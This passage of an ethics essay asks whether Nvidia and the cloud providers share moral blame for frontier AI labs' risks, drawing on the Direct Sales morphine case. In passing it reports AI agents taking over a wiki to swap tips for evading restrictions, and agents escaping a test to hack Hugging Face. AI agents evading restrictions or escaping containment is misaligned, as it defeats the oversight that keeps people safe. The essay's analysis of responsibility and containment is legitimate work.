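Few writers have examined that claim. Heim and colleagues come closest. They argue that these companies should have ethical as well as legal duties connected with the AI their customers build and run, but they reason mainly from what providers can see and do, and less from a theory of complicity. Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, proposes "infrastructure-based responsibility", but applies it to AI-enabled hacking, surveillance and influence operations against other states. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who used the example of a person with a gun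 to argue that actions belong to associations of people and things. It concludes that responsibility extends across the whole association behind an AI's action, but it focuses mostly on the people who shaped the model's judgment, a group that doesn't include chip makers. The verdicts below on Nvidia and the cloud providers therefore rest on new reasoning from the cases of guns, drugs and bombs, and are only as strong as the arguments for them.

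### Diversion and misuse

The defense is strongest against the concern about diversion, that a customer will pass the chips on to someone else. A frontier lab usually wants more chips than it can get, so passing them on would hurt its own business. It runs its chips in a few very large data centers whose locations the supplier often knows, and a lab that smuggled chips would risk losing its next delivery.

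The sales that worry export officials mostly involve obscure buyers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nvidia Is a National Security Risk* points out that Nvidia's revenue in Singapore rose from $2.3 billion in 2023 to $23.7 billion in 2025, and attributes the rise to chips on their way to China. The figure doesn't prove this, since revenue can reflect where a buyer has its office rather than where the chips go. But according to Dina's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (2026), Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its earlier customers in the region didn't make it, so better checks evidently found problems. A similar check on OpenAI would find nothing, because its identity is already well known.

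Anthropic's Dario Amodei has criticized Nvidia over its buyers. He compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea*. He seems to assume that the same chips are acceptable in an American lab like his own.

The defense is weaker against misuse. When a criminal uses a lab's model to write malware, the chip maker is about as remote from the crime as the gun makers were from the Mexican cartels. The lab runs the criminal's account, so it can intervene much more easily, and a supplier can reasonably count the lab's safeguards in its own favor. But the supplier can't expect those safeguards to stop everyone. If a lab has 200 million users and one in a million wants help with a serious crime, that is 200 people, and the supplier can't tell from the lab's reputation how many of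 them get it.

A reputation for candor also depends on what the lab has disclosed. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers later found an earlier episode OpenAI had not disclosed. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions. A supplier that trusted OpenAI because it reported its failures would have been relying on an incomplete list of them.

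### The risk in the work itself

The wiki episode doesn't look like misuse, since nobody seems to have told the agents to do it. It was a by-product of building and running capable AI agents, which is what OpenAI buys compute for.

Some of the labs' own staff think this kind of work could go far worse and might even kill everyone, a warning that suppliers rarely get from their customers. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who still works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei warned the same month that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

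A supplier can learn very little about this risk from a lab's good standing. The lab can pay its bills, obey export law and turn away criminals, and still train a model that it can't control. A careful lab is probably less dangerous than a careless one, but the supplier can't judge how careful a lab is from its registration or fame. It would have to look at how the lab tests and contains its models.

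### If the labs do nothing wrong

Suppliers have a much better argument than reputation. If the labs do nothing wrong, their suppliers have no wrong to be complicit in. Imagine that engineers design a dam with great care and inspect it every year, but it fails in an earthquake far stronger than any on record. The flood is terrible, but the company that sold the cement isn't complicit in any wrongdoing. Likewise, if it is permissible to develop frontier AI with reasonable care, and the labs take that care, then Nvidia and the cloud providers aren't complicit even if something goes badly wrong.

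I think this argument is valid, but it rests on the premise that the labs acted permissibly, and no certificate can prove that a customer is "legitimate" in that sense. A supplier that relies on the argument has to defend the labs' testing, monitoring and pace of development, where the evidence is mixed. It can't just point out that the labs are well-known companies that obey the law.

The argument also doesn't cover a case in which each lab acts reasonably but the industry as a whole moves recklessly. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter saying that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. If they are right, each lab could be moving faster than it thinks wise because stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. A supplier to several labs helps set the industry's pace and can consider that pace as well as each lab's conduct,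 much as the opioid distributors could have looked at the pills going to a whole county instead of one pharmacy.

Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied that nobody is pushing the labs to release untested products. He is right that no one orders them to, but competitors can still put them under pressure.

### Wrongful, permissible or required

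Coxon's accusation suggests that frontier development, at least as the two labs now do it, is wrong because it puts billions of people at risk without asking them, and most of them will never own a share in either company. Nobody would let an airline sell tickets for a plane that its own safety staff gave a 10% chance of crashing, and those passengers would at least have chosen to board. If this view is right, suppliers who understand the risk are contributing to a serious wrong, however well the labs are run in other respects. The weak point is Hubinger's 10% estimate. Unlike a plane's crash rate, it can't be based on past cases, so it is a judgment that other experts can reasonably reject.

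Amodei defends what he calls a middle way. In an essay quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), he argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, but that "building it too fast is reckless". The view that development is permissible at the right pace is probably the most useful one for suppliers. But a supplier that cites Amodei has to deal with his opinion that development is currently going too fast and must slow down. He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators permanent access, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted only the first on its own, since the other two require cooperation from others.

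Others think the world needs AI as soon as possible. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if AI brought a cure forward by six months, it could save about 5 million lives. Huang has argued for developing AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), and thinks better AI will help monitor and contain other AI. If fast development is a duty, a supplier might do wrong by refusing a lab. But this view also depends on how large the risk is. If going faster added even one percentage point to the chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, as many as cancer kills in eight years. Huang thinks the risk is negligible, but he also says companies should pause if a product becomes unsafe, so even on his view a supplier needs to know whether that has happened.

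People can agree on every fact about a lab's legal standing and still disagree about whether that standing clears its suppliers. They disagree about how dangerous the work is and whether the lab is being careful enough.

### How compute compares with morphine

In *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case about a morphine wholesaler and a registered doctor named Tate, the Supreme Court explained which facts counted against the seller. We can use those facts to test the suppliers' position.

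| | Morphine for Tate | Compute for a frontier lab | Likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted good | Only registered buyers could have it | Export controls apply, but an American lab needs no license to buy | Weak |
| Warning in the orders | About 180 times an average doctor's needs | Huge orders reveal frontier training, but not wrongdoing | Partial |
| Knowledge of an unlawful purpose | The company knew that Tate was breaking the law | The labs' purpose is lawful and public | Fails |
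| Active promotion | Catalogs, discounts and a red sticker | Investment, credit and calls for speed | Fairly close |
| Stake in the outcome | Profits from illegal resale | Sales, rent and shares in the labs | Larger, but in a lawful business |

Rutledge thought a large order of morphine was suspicious in a way that a large order of sugar wasn't, because morphine was restricted. Compute for an American lab is legally closer to sugar. Anyone in the country may buy it, and frontier labs have no normal order size that would make a larger order look strange by comparison. A supplier that receives an order for 100,000 chips mainly learns what the lab has already announced.

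Nvidia more closely resembles the morphine seller in how it promotes its sales. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that Anthropic came to rely mostly on Amazon's and Google's chips, and that Huang regrets losing Anthropic by not backing it early. Nvidia has since put $10 billion into Anthropic and $30 billion into OpenAI, according to *Jensen Huang*, a summary of the same interview. Rutledge gave considerable latitude to merely passive sellers, and Nvidia isn't one. But he objected to promoting morphine because it mostly created illegal demand, whereas cheaper or more plentiful chips also create demand from hospitals and universities.

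Narcotics brought in about 15% of Direct Sales' revenue. Data centers bring in about 93% of Nvidia's, though far from all of that comes from frontier labs. But Direct Sales profited because Tate broke the law, while Nvidia does well if the labs succeed. Nvidia could lose tens of billions of dollars if one of them caused a disaster, so its stake also gives it a reason to want them to be careful.

Above all, Tate was committing crimes and the labs are not, at least in training powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly what they are trying to build, whereas Tate wouldn't have advertised that he was supplying addicts. An agreement to do something lawful is not a criminal conspiracy, so *Direct Sales* is nearly useless as a precedent against compute suppliers.

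The comparison with Direct Sales is more useful morally than legally. Suppose Congress had legalized the sale of morphine to addicts in 1938. A jury could not have convicted Direct Sales, but Tate's customers would have been just as addicted, and the company would have known just as well that its catalogs were making things worse. Legalization would matter morally if it meant that the public had weighed the harm and accepted it, but legislators have mostly not yet decided how much risk an AI lab may take. And because the labs are open about their work, their suppliers can't claim that they didn't know what the compute was for.

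### Whether suppliers can defer to the labs

Suppliers can argue that the labs understand the risks far better than suppliers do. A lab can test its models for months, while a chip maker sees only orders and requests for support. They can also cite a survey of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and for nearly all of these the median answer was that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible. But the experts assigned about as much responsibility to the people who govern AI, so they didn't think one party's responsibility cancels another's.

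Deferring to people who know more also means listening when they are worried. Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) reports that Huang told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he calls predictions of extinction irresponsible and unscientific. He may be right, but he can't dismiss the labs' experts when they say AI is dangerous and also use their expertise as a reason not to look into the danger himself.

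*AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Huang has also suggested the labs' alarm about AI-driven hacking doubles as a sales pitch. That suspicion is fair, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, but it fits Coxon less well, since he gave up his job. A chip maker also has its own financial reasons to play down the danger. Suspicion isn't enough to dismiss the warnings when the stakes are this high. A supplier who gave Hubinger's estimate only a 5% chance of being right would still have to accept a chance of about 0.5%, or one in 200, that AI kills everyone within a decade.

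Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has rejected a version of this deference. In October he said that companies using advanced AI should not simply rely on model makers' assurances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026). "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote, quoted in Prokerala's *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (2026). Nadella was advising companies that use the models, but if a bank shouldn't take OpenAI's word for the safety of a model that answers customers' emails, Microsoft shouldn't take it either when it supplies the compute to train the next model.

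The large suppliers also have some expertise in assessing risk. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) sets out Nvidia's own framework for assessing risks from advanced models. The framework is for Nvidia's models, none of which were then at the frontier, but people who can assess their own company's models can also ask a customer sensible questions.

### Whether chips are too general to judge

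"Our technology is general-purpose," Huang told Bloomberg in October. Nvidia's processors are inside CT scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar and casino machines, according to the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, an essay on the dangers of restricting compute, contrasts AI chips with uranium, which in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* partly supports this view, estimating that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

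This is a good argument against treating every chip as a weapon, but a much weaker defense of a particular sale. Steel is general-purpose too, but a steel company that fills an order for rifle barrels knows they will be used in rifles. When Nvidia or Oracle supplies tens of thousands of the most advanced chips to a frontier lab, it knows roughly what the lab will do with them. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that companies whose civilian AI systems are likely to end up in wars must address the reasonably foreseeable outcomes if they want to reduce their moral responsibility. The paper is about AI systems, not chips, but a frontier lab's use of chips is easier to foresee than the use of a translation program on a battlefield.

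Epoch AI also expects that the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. As that share grows, it becomes harder for a supplier to defend its business by pointing to customers such as hospitals.

### Power that nobody gave the suppliers

In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026), Huang said there is "a limit to the judgment we apply" to what other companies do with Nvidia's products. This is the most serious of the three defenses. Nobody elected Nvidia, and if it decided which labs were safe enough to have chips, it could ruin a company by mistake, or favor the labs it partly owns and justify the decision on safety grounds. *Draconian measures can increase the risk* goes further and warns that heavy controls on AI could help those in charge lock in their power permanently.

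But suppliers already decide who gets compute, on grounds that have little to do with safety. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft has given chips to its own Copilot assistant ahead of its cloud customers. Nvidia's tighter vetting in one region left more than half of its earlier customers there without clearance to buy, and the company chooses which labs to invest in. Huang also appears willing to judge a lab's conduct. When asked whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, he answered, "It's a hypothetical, but yes," and added that he would talk to the company first.

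The objection is a better reason to limit how suppliers use their power than to ignore how labs behave. A supplier should refuse a lab only over serious dangers, under published standards that apply equally to labs it owns shares in. It could leave most of the judging to third-party auditors and make compute conditional on safety practices they had verified. Huang supports such auditors, and Nadella has backed outside evaluators too, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate* (2026). Nvidia also has less power over some labs than people assume, since Anthropic could keep working on Amazon's and Google's chips.

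It would be better still for legislators to set the limits, but a company that says so should be willing to let them. Huang said in September that AI needs no new laws. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* reports that in an earlier fight over whether chip makers must offer chips to American buyers before Chinese ones, Nvidia's lobbyists dismissed the proposals as the work of "A.I. doomers". Nvidia is free to oppose a bad bill, but its position is weak if it tells critics that these choices belong to the public while telling legislators that they needn't make any.

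### Verdicts by supplier position

Nvidia has a nearly complete defense against blame for diversion by the best-known labs, and a good one against blame for crimes by their users. It has no such defense for the risks of frontier development itself, where it depends on the labs being careful enough. It knows less than a cloud provider about what each lab is doing, which makes it less blameworthy for missing a particular failure. But it also invests in the labs and urges them to go faster, so it can't describe itself as a distant parts supplier. If development turns out to be reckless, I think Nvidia will share some of the blame. Its call for speed already deserves criticism, whatever its customers do, because it is Nvidia's own conduct. A chip maker that sold the same hardware without investing in the labs or urging them to go faster would be in a better position.

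Independent clouds, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, have the best claim to the presumptive version of the defense. They rent compute to a lab that has passed reasonable checks, and they don't share directly in its profits if they own no stake in it. But they can lose the presumption faster than Nvidia can, because they supply the lab every day and can see roughly how it uses the chips. A small cloud company that depends on one lab has little leverage over it. That is a good excuse for failing to change the lab's behavior, but only a partial excuse for continuing to serve the lab if the company knows it is reckless.

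A lab's good reputation excuses a cloud provider less than any other outside supplier if the provider owns part of the lab, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Suppliers rely on reputation when they lack better evidence, and a part-owner that also runs the data centers can usually get better evidence. It also gains directly when the lab moves ahead of its rivals. It would still normally deserve less blame than the lab, because it doesn't make the lab's decisions. Amazon behaved well if, as reported, it raised concerns in June about the security of Anthropic's Fable 5, even though Anthropic lost two weeks of business as a result.

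Google can't use the defense for its own model, Gemini. It has to answer as a developer, by showing that it built Gemini carefully. When it supplies Anthropic, which it partly owns, it is in the same position as Amazon.

### What suppliers should do even if they aren't to blame

All of these suppliers could be blameless so far and still have duties about what happens next.

A supplier should ask for a lab's unpublished safety records before signing a contract, and ask more questions when the lab plans a much larger model than its last one. It needn't ask these questions of a university that rents a few hundred chips to study proteins. When *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* appeared in 2023, American cloud providers had no general duty even to verify who their customers were, and they still have no legal duty to ask whether a well-known lab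 is working safely.

Suppliers should also avoid encouraging recklessness, both in their speeches and in their contracts. Suppose a lab has agreed to pay $2 billion a month for compute whether or not the lab uses it. If a test goes badly and the lab wants to pause training for three months, it will owe $6 billion for chips it may not be able to use for anything else. The supplier could let the lab postpone those payments when an outside evaluator agrees that the pause is for safety. That would make pausing cheaper without the supplier dictating what the lab builds.

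Nvidia has helped by promising $250 million of computing time over five years for British research on AI safety. That is a lot for a university but only about eight hours of Nvidia's recent profits. Huang says Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying its designs, while most labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects the labs to reverse that, and suppliers could speed the change by selling compute for safety tests at a discount.

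The remaining duty is to respond to warnings. According to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a cloud provider may be able to remove a dangerous model from use completely. The paper recommends that labs, regulators and compute providers agree in advance on how to handle an emergency. The agreement would need to list which machines run which model, so that the provider could stop one model without cutting off hospitals that rely on the others. It should also specify who can order a shutdown outside working hours.

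A chip seller can't respond that quickly, but it can decide beforehand what would make it delay a shipment. Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September that if labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". By then OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Three weeks later he still called cutting off an irresponsible developer a hypothetical, and he didn't say what a lab would have to do to make it a real possibility.
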